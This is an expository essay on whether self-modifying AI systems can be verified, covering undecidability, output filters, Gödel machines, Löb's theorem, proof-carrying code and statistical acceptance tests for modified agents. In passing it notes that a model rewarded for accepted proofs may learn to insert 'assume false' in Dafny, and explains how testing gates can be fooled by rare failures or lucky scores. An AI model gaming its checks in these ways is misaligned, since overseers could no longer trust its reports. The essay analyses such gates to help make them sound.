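All these results assume that somebody can state the desired property mathematically. That is easy for "a small change to this image does not change its label" but not for "every photograph of a cat receives the label cat", and a faster checker would not make the second property easier to state.

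### From a network to an agent

A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of full length. If it always picks the most probable next token, it is a finite function, and a table could in principle list all its answers. A single pass through the network is also limited in what it can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input.

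An agent runs the network repeatedly and can write to files and read them later. The network then acts like the fixed instructions of a Turing machine, with the files as its tape. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model with an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine without changing its weights. If the memory can grow without limit, no program can decide, for every initial content of the memory, whether such an agent eventually halts. Changing a prompt or a stored file can therefore raise an undecidable question even when the network stays the same.

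Melo and colleagues make a similar point about agents that call a language model in a loop. The software that runs the model usually stops each call after a fixed number of tokens, but nothing guarantees that the whole system halts. They propose a counter for the entire system, or a built-in parameter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

### The dispute over machines that halt

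Melo and colleagues call an AI aligned if its outputs always satisfy a given judge function. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a test of this for arbitrary AIs. They argue that designers should instead build systems from components and operations known to preserve the desired property. They also want every system to halt. In their view, this makes alignment and other properties decidable, though "not necessarily tractable".

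The planners with bounded loops always halt, but whether they are always right is undecidable, so halting alone is not enough. The argument works for Melo and colleagues' main example because their network's inputs also have a fixed length of L bits. A program can therefore run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function to each output. The title of their paper overstates this result, which also depends on the number of inputs being finite.

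Another proposal is a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any possible reward. If the reward is at most 100 and the penalty after t seconds is e^(0.1t), continuing is a net loss after about 46 seconds. But the penalty stops the system only if the system responds to it, which somebody would have to verify. A counter that switches the system off works whether or not the system responds to penalties.

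Their proposed output filter is stronger because it avoids having to judge the model. The system runs the judge function on each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a safe default. In the delivery example, the default could be the old planner's round. A combined program would run p, give q a fixed time limit, and use q's round only if it is valid and shorter than p's. This program never returns a worse round than p, even if q is badly flawed. However, it takes longer than p, and it is an improvement only if q finds a shorter valid round for some order within the time limit, which no gate can always determine in advance. The filter also depends on a judge function that can identify bad outputs.

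Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can list all the first-order sentences (statements about the members of a structure, built with "for every" and "there is") that are true in every finite structure. The theorem can be explained with a table that records a machine's complete run, with one row for each step. If the machine halts after 40 steps, 41 rows are enough, but if it never halts, no finite table can hold the complete run. So the sentence "this is not a complete record of a halting run" is true of every finite table exactly when the machine never halts.

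Gumbau Mezquita grants that a program can check any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, although this may be intractable. He objects that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become. This does not refute the decidable case that Melo and colleagues describe, in which the system's size is fixed. Even if the system may change, there are only finitely many configurations below any given size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies when one check has to cover all finite sizes. A gate that examines each successor when it is proposed does not need such a check, but it does need enough time for each examination.

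His second argument concerns the next self-modification. Let Φ be a computable procedure that turns the text of any program x into the text of its successor Φ(x), and let P be a safety property. He proves that, under certain conditions, no program can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) match on P, meaning that both have it or both lack it. From this he concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to have P will still have it after its next change.

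His own example shows that the conclusion does not follow. Let P be the property of halting on every input, and let Φ(x) behave like x on input 0 and run forever on every other input. The successor Φ(x) never has P, so for a program known to have P, the question is easy to decide because the answer is always no. The theorem holds in this case only because it is undecidable whether x itself has P.

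He is right about other self-modifications. Let P be the property of returning a valid round for order 0, and let Φ(x) be the program that handles every order n the way x handles order n + 1. Then Φ(x) has P exactly when x returns a valid round for order 1. Knowing that x has P does not help determine this, so no program can always tell whether Φ(x) will still have P.

Gumbau Mezquita then claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The output filter is a counterexample, because a planner could revise its route-finding method every night and still never return an invalid round, as long as it cannot alter the filter or the fallback. He acknowledges that limiting a system to certain kinds of modification can avoid his theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether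 a system with such a limit still counts as general.

He also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help, because a weaker supervisor sees only part of the system's behaviour and an equally capable one needs a supervisor itself. The first reason assumes that a weak checker can only observe outputs on a limited set of inputs. But a checker can also read the code, and the proof about x + x covered all 2^64 inputs with four cases. He warns about systems that start running before the check is complete, but this is easily prevented by keeping p in service until the gate has decided whether to accept q.

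### Almost all programs

Another way to narrow the question is to let the gate fail on a small share of programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved a result that makes this look promising. They studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end, counting a machine as not halting if its head falls off that end. A fast program correctly decides the halting problem for a share of these n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

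The program runs a machine for at most n steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or its head falls off the end of the tape before repeating a state. A large random machine usually enters a new state at each of its early steps, and each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, which eventually falls off the end with probability one. Half of all machines fall off at the first step, but the walk needs about 6,400 steps to reach a 99% chance of having fallen off.

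The result has little bearing on useful programs, because a machine that falls off the tape almost at once has hardly computed anything. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that the proof fails for tapes without an end, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still listed that case as open. With either kind of tape, about 13.5% of large machines contain no instruction to halt, so a program can easily determine that they never will.

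Hamkins and Miasnikov also warn that almost every text is a trivial program if texts with syntax errors count as programs. Valmari calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result". He describes a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. Almost all programs in this version are easy to judge, yet it can express everything C++ can.

In other languages, the hard cases do not become rare. Valmari considers languages in which a program can end with a block of raw data that it can read. In each such language, every three-way tester must answer "I don't know" on at least a fixed positive share of the programs up to a given length, once that length is large enough. This share depends on the language and not on the tester, and it may be tiny. For example, if the instructions that make the data matter take up 20 characters from an alphabet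 of 100, only one program in 10^40 begins with them.

None of these percentages describes the candidates a gate receives, because a proposer who edits a working delivery planner does not choose texts at random. Nearly all random texts would be useless as planners.

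## Requiring a proof with each modification

No program can always determine whether a candidate is better, but a program can always check whether a given proof of that claim is correct. A gate can therefore require the proposer to supply a proof with each modification. It accepts the candidate if the proof is correct and keeps the incumbent otherwise. The proposer then has the hard part, which is finding the proof.

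### Checking instead of finding

A formal proof is a list of statements that ends with the claim being proved. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". A checker goes through the list line by line, so it always halts. The gate becomes a total program C(p, q, π), where π is the proof. It accepts q only if π is correct and ends with the required claim, for example J(q) > J(p).

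This gate is sound if its axioms are true and its inference rules preserve truth, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. If a candidate performs badly whenever the gate accepts it, no correct proof can show that it is better. The gate would accept such a proof, and the candidate would then perform badly, which would make the proof's conclusion false.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to ordinary software in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. Users gave an operating system small programs for filtering network traffic, each with a proof that it used only the memory assigned to it. The system checked the proof in a few milliseconds and then ran the filter at full speed without further checks.

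Proofs can be extremely long, and no program can calculate, for every claim, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a gate could check every text up to that length and decide whether the claim has a proof, a question that is undecidable for the usual axioms of arithmetic. In practice, a gate imposes a length limit and rejects longer proofs.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that looks for its own improvements and proves that they are worth making. The design has five parts:

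1. **Axioms.** The initial program contains axioms about the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the rewards, the environment, arithmetic and probability. They also describe the initial program itself.
2. **Utility function.** A further axiom defines the goal, for example the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. Time spent looking for proofs counts as a cost.
3. **Proof searcher.** While an ordinary problem solver deals with the environment, a second routine runs short programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule or recording the observed contents of the machine's memory, so they cannot add an invalid step.
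4. **Target theorem.** The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program at time t gives higher utility than continuing with the old one.
5. **Switch.** If it finds the proof early enough, the machine starts the new program at time t. The new program may overwrite everything except the hardware's own records, including the proof searcher.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof-writing programs. Each program w has a probability P(w) that shrinks with its length, and in phase i the searcher runs every w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for 2^i · P(w) steps. Suppose a program with probability 2^(−10) needs 1,000 steps to write the proof. It gets 1,024 steps in phase 20, by the end of which the search has taken at most about 2.1 million steps. If the program were 50 bits longer, the search could take up to 75,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls this search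 optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to cause delays like this.

His main theorem is that if the machine finds a target theorem, switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine therefore does not simply take the first candidate that beats the incumbent. Suppose switching to candidate A is worth 12, while continuing to search is worth 13 because the searcher will probably find something better soon. The target theorem for A is then false, so the machine should keep searching. If continuing were worth only 11, switching to A would be better.

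Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", but it is compared only with what the existing searcher would go on to find. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also sets no deadline for the first switch, which may never happen. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true. An axiom that memory never fails can be consistent but false, and so justify a harmful switch. For unreliable hardware, Schmidhuber suggests proving statements about probabilities instead.

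Zhang and colleagues report that recent self-improving systems, including some named after the Gödel machine, rely on benchmarks and statistical estimates instead of such proofs.

### A provable improvement and an open question

Suppose that a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and that a candidate replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2. For n = 0, both give 0. If they agree for some n, they also agree for n + 1, because the loop adds n + 1 to its total and

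n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

They therefore agree for every n, so a proof of a few lines covers infinitely many inputs.

A proof about speed also needs axioms about how long each instruction takes. If each pass through the loop takes three steps and the formula takes three steps in total, the two are equally fast at n = 1. The formula is faster from n = 2 onwards, and at n = 1,000,000 it takes 3 steps while the loop takes 3,000,000. At n = 0, however, the loop takes no steps and the formula still takes three. A gate that requires a gain on every input must therefore reject the candidate, while one that compares total time can accept it if the program rarely receives 0. Schmidhuber notes that a proof need not calculate either utility, only show which is higher.

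Now suppose another candidate plans shorter delivery rounds than p, but first looks for two primes that add up to 2n + 2, where n is the order number. For order 9, it finds 3 and 17. If no such pair exists, it returns an invalid round. The search always ends because there are only finitely many pairs to try. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, this candidate is better than p on every order, and if it is false, the candidate fails on an order that p serves correctly.

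Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved it. The proposer therefore has no proof to submit, and the gate keeps p. A Gödel machine would continue searching for a proof. The proposer could instead make a weaker claim that covers only the order numbers the firm uses. If those never exceed a billion, a finite calculation can supply the proof the gate requires.

A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be a short disproof. If the gate's axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, no counterexample exists, so the conjecture is true. The candidate would then be a real improvement that the gate could never accept.

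### Improvements that have no proof

Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is such a case, but one is easy to construct. Let T be the gate's proof system, and assume that everything T proves is true. By the recursion theorem, there is a program g that, on input 0, searches all the proofs in T and returns 1 if it finds a proof that g never returns 1. If T contained such a proof, g would find it and return 1, so T would have proved something false. T therefore contains no such proof, and g never returns 1.

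Under the simple score, the one-line program that returns 1 improves on g. A proof of this in T would also yield a proof that g never returns 1, and T has no such proof. The gate can therefore never accept this replacement, even though it is an improvement. Showing that it is an improvement requires assuming that T proves only truths, which T itself cannot prove.

Like every other sound gate, a gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many improvements. Neither unlimited time to search for proofs nor a finite table of corrections would change that. Moser and colleagues explain that a program can list all the pairs the gate would accept by checking every possible proof in turn, but no program can list all the pairs in which q is better than p. If one could, selecting the pairs in which q is the one-line program would give a list of all programs that never return 1, which is impossible.

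Schmidhuber answers "Not at all" to the question of whether Rice's theorem causes problems, since the machine cannot profit from an improvement whose usefulness is undecidable and "will therefore simply ignore it". This is a good answer to the worry that undecidability might lead the machine to accept something harmful, but he also concedes that the proof requirement excludes some improvements. "Ignore" understates the computation involved, because the machine generally can't tell when no proof exists and may keep looking for one.

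He adds that people are no better off if there is no proof. But they have other options. The delivery firm could try the Goldbach candidate on ordinary orders and accept the small risk of an invalid round.

He also argues that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine with a limited lifetime. In a finite and fully described world, exhaustive simulation would settle every comparison, but the machine's lifetime would end before the simulation finished, so the machine still depends on finding a short proof.

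### Adding stronger axioms

One remedy is to add the missing truth, "g never returns 1", as an axiom. The gate can then accept the one-line replacement for g. However, the same construction works for the enlarged system and produces another program, with a true property that the system cannot prove. The same happens after each further addition, provided that a program can list the axioms.

Turing examined such sequences in 1939. At each stage he added the axiom that the previous system is consistent, and he let the sequence continue past infinitely many stages. Every true Π₁ claim is provable in some system built this way. But the description of that system can have the claim built into it, and confirming that the description is legitimate is then as hard as confirming the claim. The sequence therefore gives no general method for finding the true claims that a gate's system cannot prove.

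*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should use its failed proofs to decide which axioms to add. Suppose an attempt to settle a question x has reduced it to three simpler questions. If x is undecidable in the current system, at least one of the three must be undecidable too, since their answers would otherwise settle x. The system can then add either answer to that question as an axiom and remain consistent. Three independent undecidable questions give 2³ = 8 possible successors, each still incomplete.

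In their comparison, they treat the Gödel machine as limited to the consequences of its initial axioms, overlooking that it can record observations as theorems, including new facts about the environment. They are right about purely mathematical questions, because observing a finite computation adds nothing that sufficiently strong axioms could not already prove.

Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a finite search cannot tell which of the simpler questions are undecidable, and that some of the extensions it suggests will be inconsistent. A system also cannot prove from inside that these extensions are consistent. Even a consistent extension can be false, which is a further problem for a gate. T remains consistent if we add the false axiom "g returns 1". A gate using that system could accept a planner that waits for g to return 1 before planning each round. The planner would never return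 anything, and no contradiction would ever reveal the mistake. Their method generates systems to explore, but doesn't make acting on what those systems prove safe.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A further difficulty arises if the candidate q will itself approve later modifications by proof, adopting any change that it can prove safe in T. The incumbent p cannot examine all these changes in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever q proves safe really is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied programs that approve successors very similar to themselves, like a tile repeating across a floor. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most direct way of building such a program.

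**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Write □A for "T proves A". The proof uses three facts, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that □A and □(if A, then B) together imply □B.
- T proves that □A implies □□A.

By a construction similar to a quine, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then A". Now suppose that T proves "if □A, then A". The argument has four steps:

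1. Since L is equivalent to "if □L, then A", T proves that □L implies □(if □L, then A).
2. T also proves that □L implies □□L. Combining the two, T proves that □L implies □A.
3. By our assumption, T therefore proves that □L implies A.
4. But "if □L, then A" is equivalent to L, so T proves L and hence □L. By step 3, T proves A.

Let A be "the flooded road is safe". If p could prove in T that a proof of A guarantees A, then T would prove that the flooded road is safe. If p could prove in T the general guarantee it needs, T would prove that every road is safe. So if T is sound, p cannot prove the general guarantee, even though it is true.

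A formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. A program that starts with T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five modifications, only T₀ is left. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this limit with two infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen minimum strength.

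*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes adding a predicate for what one may rightly assert. A system can then affirm that its theorems are assertible without being able to conclude, in every case, that what is assertible is true. *Löb-Safe Logics* examines the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief. One of them assumes only that an agent never believes a contradiction. If A is a contradiction, this assumption is equivalent to "if the agent believes A, then A is true", so by Löb's theorem the agent believes A. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this result.

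The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber points out that a target theorem covers all the later self-modifications that a switch leads to, because they contribute to the switch's utility. But the machine cannot prove their value by assuming that whatever its axioms prove is true. It may find another way, such as proving that it would make the same later changes after the switch, only sooner.

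The later paper *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability, starting from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Its first theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected utility by choosing its responses to all possible observations at once. If only outward behaviour affects utility, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every plan that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some plan without it.

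They describe their results as sketches and find this theorem unsatisfying, because the agent makes a single choice and never has to trust a later decision. A second theorem covers agents that choose step by step, but assumes that their choices do not work against each other. The assumption about outward behaviour is also restrictive for a gate, because it excludes any benefit from running faster. The theorems show that certain agents have no reason to change themselves, but not how to recognise a change that would be an improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than its predecessor and still trustworthy.

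An engineer can avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the programs it checks. Each candidate then needs a proof about its own performance, and the same checker is used for every candidate. No program has to prove that the checker's axioms are true, although the engineer still has to believe that they are.

### Systems in everyday use and their cost

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa, completed in 2009, verifies its own more powerful successors. It begins with a small checker that accepts only proofs with every elementary step written out. The user writes a second checker that accepts larger steps, and uses the first to prove that every statement the second accepts a proof of also has an elementary proof. Milawa then adopts the second checker. Repeating this process up to an eleventh level lets Milawa accept proofs that would be far too long to write out in elementary steps.

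Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because each checker only has to show that its successor accepts nothing the elementary rules could not prove, not that those rules prove only truths. The drawback is that the successors can prove only the same theorems as the original, though with less work. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate theorem prover to verify Milawa down to its machine code. The software that runs it is 7,500 lines of verified machine code, and the proofs for all the levels take up about 4 gigabytes.

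Xavier Leroy's CompCert translates programs written in C into machine code. Leroy proved once that any program the compiler produces behaves as the source code prescribes, so each compiled program doesn't need its own proof. For one difficult step, assigning variables to the processor's registers, CompCert uses an unverified method and checks the result with a verified checker. In 2009, Leroy reported that the work took 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs and about three person-years, and that the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues spent six processor-years testing a development version with random programs and found no case in which it silently produced wrong code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

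The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work it can take to update a proof after a change. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C behave as its specification requires. The proof had about 200,000 lines, and the whole verification effort took roughly 20 person-years. One later change affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. A project that modifies its software every week could not keep up with this much work if people had to write all the proofs.

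### Proofs written by language models

Language models may reduce the work of proving each modification, and their output need not be trusted, because the gate checks it. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and on 27% in Lean. On a simpler task, adding the missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

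Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks also from 2025, the best model wrote a correct specification for about half the tasks and found a proof for fewer than 5% on its first attempt. The proof rate will probably rise soon, and a failed proof does no harm because the gate rejects it. A wrong specification is more dangerous because the gate accepts a correct proof of the wrong claim.

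A gate must also reject proofs that introduce their own assumptions. In Dafny, the line "assume false" makes every later claim provable, and a model rewarded for each accepted proof may learn to use it.

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, used Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then tested it with large numbers of malformed files and found two faults, neither of which contradicted the theorem. One was in the part that reads archives, which the proof did not cover, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

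### What a correct proof can miss

The delivery firm might require a proof that every stop in a round is an address on the order. An empty round meets this condition because it has no stops. If the firm also requires every address on the order to appear in the round, the empty round is ruled out, but the van could still visit one customer twice. The gate cannot detect such omissions because the specification is its only information about what the firm meant.

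A proof can also rest on a wrong description of the machine. The proof about the formula n(n + 1)/2 concerns whole numbers of any size, while a typical processor keeps only the last 64 bits of a result. At n = 2^32, the correct sum is about 9.2 × 10^18, which fits into 64 bits, and the slow loop returns it. The formula returns 2,147,483,648 because the product n(n + 1) is too large for 64 bits. Only a proof about 64-bit arithmetic would reveal this error, which can be fixed by dividing whichever of n and n + 1 is even by 2 before multiplying.

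Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in CompCert. The compiler generated an instruction containing the number −44,432 for a field whose minimum is −32,768, because the formal description of the processor omitted that limit. Another program in the toolchain rejected the instruction, so the error caused no silent damage. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, revealed a wider gap. Programs could extract secrets from small differences in a processor's timing, and the proofs of seL4 did not model timing.

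For a learned system, there may be no adequate specification. Suppose that q is p retrained on last month's orders. The firm wants shorter rounds next year, but proving that q will provide them requires axioms about next year's orders and traffic, which nobody has. Engineers could assume that next year will resemble last month, but the proof would be only as reliable as that assumption. With a language model, even the goal is hard to state. Engineers can prove that a new version uses no more memory than the old one, but "gives more helpful answers" has no agreed formal definition. They can replace it with "scores higher on these 1,000 questions", but they can check that by running both versions, so the gate no longer needs a proof.

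## Testing a modified program on a sample of tasks

A delivery firm that runs planners p and q on 1,000 orders learns exactly how they compare on those orders. If the orders are a random sample of all the orders the firm cares about, it can also use statistics to infer, with a known risk of error, how the planners will compare on the rest.

### What a test estimates

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that a Gödel machine needs with a statistical test. They start from a distribution P of tasks and a score r(s, z) between 0 and 1 for program s on task z. The value of s is its average score on a random task Z from P:

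U(s) = E[r(s, Z)].

The test estimates the gain μ = U(q) − U(p). If q returns a valid round for 83% of the orders in P and p does so for 81%, the gain is 0.02.

The gate draws a task at random, runs both programs on it and records q's score minus p's. With pass-or-fail scoring, this difference is 1 if only q succeeds, −1 if only p succeeds and 0 otherwise. Because both programs face the same tasks, neither can score higher just because it was given easier ones.

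A test supports a claim only about the distribution it samples. For example, testing a program on random draws from a benchmark of 500 tasks estimates its average score on those 500 tasks, which the gate could find by running them all. A claim about a larger set of tasks requires a reason to think the 500 resemble a random sample of that set.

If q is a network that the firm obtained by retraining p, testing q can justify installing that network but not adopting the retraining method, which might produce a worse network next time. To test the method, Wu and colleagues require a fresh training run for every observation.

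### What a confidence level means

If a candidate is no better than p, a test with 95% confidence accepts it in at most 5% of repeated random samples. The test's power is the probability that it accepts a candidate with a gain of a stated size.

The 5% limits the probability that the gate accepts a candidate that is no better than p, but the share of accepted candidates that are no better than p can be much higher. Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 candidates, of which 100 have a gain of 2 points and 900 have none, and the power for a gain of 2 points is 80%. On average, the gate accepts 80 of the good candidates and up to 45 of the others, so up to 36% of those it accepts are no better than p. If only 10 of the 1,000 were good, that share could reach 86% with the same test.

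The 5% figure also holds only if the firm fixes the candidate, the number of tasks and the pass mark before drawing the tasks. If the firm retests a useless candidate on fresh orders until it passes, the probability of accepting it within ten attempts can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A gate that must check results as they arrive can use a betting method, which Wu and colleagues also describe. In one version, the gate starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.25 whenever only q succeeds and by 0.75 whenever only p succeeds. If q is no better than p, the stake does not grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore stop and accept q as soon as the stake reaches 20. For example, 27 successes for q alone and 10 for p alone bring the stake to about 23.

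### How many tasks a test needs

The simplest test of Wu and colleagues uses a fixed number n of paired tasks. It accepts q if q's average lead in the sample exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n), where α is the permitted probability of a false acceptance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average, shows that this rule keeps to α. The same inequality shows that the test accepts a candidate with gain μ with probability at least 1 − β if

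n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For 5% false acceptance and 80% power, α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The two square roots are 1.731 and 1.269, which add up to about 3, so n has to be about 18/μ². Detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 1,800 paired tasks, and a gain of 2 points takes about 45,000. With 45,000 pairs, q has to lead by 1.15 points in the sample to be accepted. A candidate with no real gain reaches that lead at most 5% of the time, and one with a real gain of 2 points falls short of it at most 20% of the time.

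The formula gives a number of tasks that is always enough, but an exact test may need far fewer. The formula's number covers even two programs that succeed on entirely different tasks, while a candidate that changes a few lines of p usually gets the same result as p on most tasks. An exact test can ignore the tasks on which the results agree. If q is no better than p, the chance that q is the program that succeeds on each remaining task is at most one half.

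Suppose that on 1,000 orders, q alone succeeds on 60 and p alone on 40. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses only 2.8% of the time, so the exact test accepts q. The simpler test would reject q on the same data, because with 1,000 pairs it requires a lead of 7.7 points and q leads by only 2. If the programs differ on 10% of tasks, the exact test needs roughly 1,600 pairs to detect a gain of 2 points with 80% power. The gate's test has to be fixed before the results are known.

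### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The test can achieve these rates, 80% and 5%, because it solves an easier problem than the one Moser and colleagues studied. They proved that no coin-flipping gate can meet even the looser limits of 2/3 and 1/3 for every pair of programs. To be sure of halting, the test has to give every run a deadline, so it estimates only a bounded score, from a sample of orders.

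The 80% applies only to gains of at least 2 points. Suppose q behaves exactly like p except on one order in ten million, where q succeeds and p fails. A sample of 45,000 orders has less than a 0.5% chance of containing such an order. In every other sample, the two programs have identical results, so the gate treats q as it would treat a copy of p, which it accepts at most 5% of the time. It therefore accepts this real improvement less than 5.5% of the time. The same argument works for any fixed sample size, because the difference can always be made rarer. In the formula, halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed.

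The gate could instead keep sampling until the evidence is strong enough. With a suitable mixture of smaller and smaller bets, the betting method eventually accepts any candidate with a real gain, with probability one. If there is no gain, the gate may keep sampling forever, just as a procedure for a semi-decidable question may run forever when the answer is no.

A margin makes a fixed sample size possible again. If the firm accepts that candidates with gains between 0 and 2 points may pass or fail, 45,000 pairs are enough to test any candidate, whatever its code.

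Suppose that installing a new planner is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 1 point. Raising the gate's pass mark from 1.15 to 2.15 points accounts for this. With the same 45,000 pairs, the gate then accepts candidates with gains of up to 1 point at most 5% of the time, and those with gains of at least 3 points at least 80% of the time. Neither guarantee covers gains between 1 and 3 points. This range is still 2 points wide, and narrowing it requires a larger sample or a more efficient test.

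### No failures in 3,000 trials

Testing can also limit how often a program fails. If a planner fails on a share f of all orders, the probability that it gets through 3,000 random orders without a failure is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when f is 0.1%, and smaller when f is larger. A clean run of 3,000 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. More generally, n clean trials give a limit of about 3/n. (Wu and colleagues give a slightly higher limit of 0.19% for 2,000 clean simulations, because they use a two-sided interval.)

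For a firm with 1,000 orders a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean an average of one failure a day. Showing that failures occur at most once in a million orders would take about 3 million trials without a failure. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 trials.

This is a serious weakness when rare failures are expensive. Suppose q saves €1 on every order, but once in 10,000 orders it sends the van down a flooded road and causes €50,000 of damage. On average, q loses €4 per order, but a test on 3,000 orders will probably show only the saving. Even if the flood is in the sample, a score between 0 and 1 may count it as one failed order among many. Wu and colleagues therefore warn that their test does not limit catastrophic losses.

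Engineers can look for such faults by testing more orders near rivers than the firm normally receives. This works only if someone suspects where the fault is, and engineers must then reweight the results to estimate the ordinary failure rate. An output filter is more reliable for a hazard that the firm can describe in advance, because its reliability does not depend on how often the planner proposes a dangerous round.

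### Systems that test instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and relies on tests instead of proofs. The agent consists of a fixed language model and a Python program that supplies the model's instructions and tools. The system keeps an archive of agents and, in each of 80 rounds, picks one, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.

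Because tests are expensive, the system runs more of them on promising agents. Each new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, about 50 more. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, the system tested an agent on 200 tasks if the agent had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two.

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. In the second experiment, which used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower final score on the full benchmark is unsurprising, because an agent that can solve 30.7% of the benchmark typically scores 6 or 7 points too high or too low on 50 random tasks,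 and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky agents. A gate that relies on the winning score therefore overestimates the gain, which has to be measured on fresh tasks.

Other results suggest that much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's 14.2%, although the search had never used Polyglot. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The Polyglot experiment provides weaker evidence, because its best agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent.

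The archive admits any working agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, so it is not a gate in the strict sense. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score from parent to child. A gate that required a higher score at every step would have blocked this route to the best agent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators" of general progress in AI, because benchmarks may not measure qualities such as robustness. They also warn that changes that raise a score may introduce vulnerabilities. Their method assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself.

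Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption is unreliable. A high-scoring agent can have much weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one. Their system therefore chooses which agent to modify based on the pooled results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 36 of 60 tasks, but its two descendants have solved only 12 of 60 each. Agent B has solved 24 of 60, and its two descendants 33 each. A has the higher score, but A and its descendants have solved 33% of their tasks overall, compared with 50% for B and its descendants, so the system is more likely to modify B.

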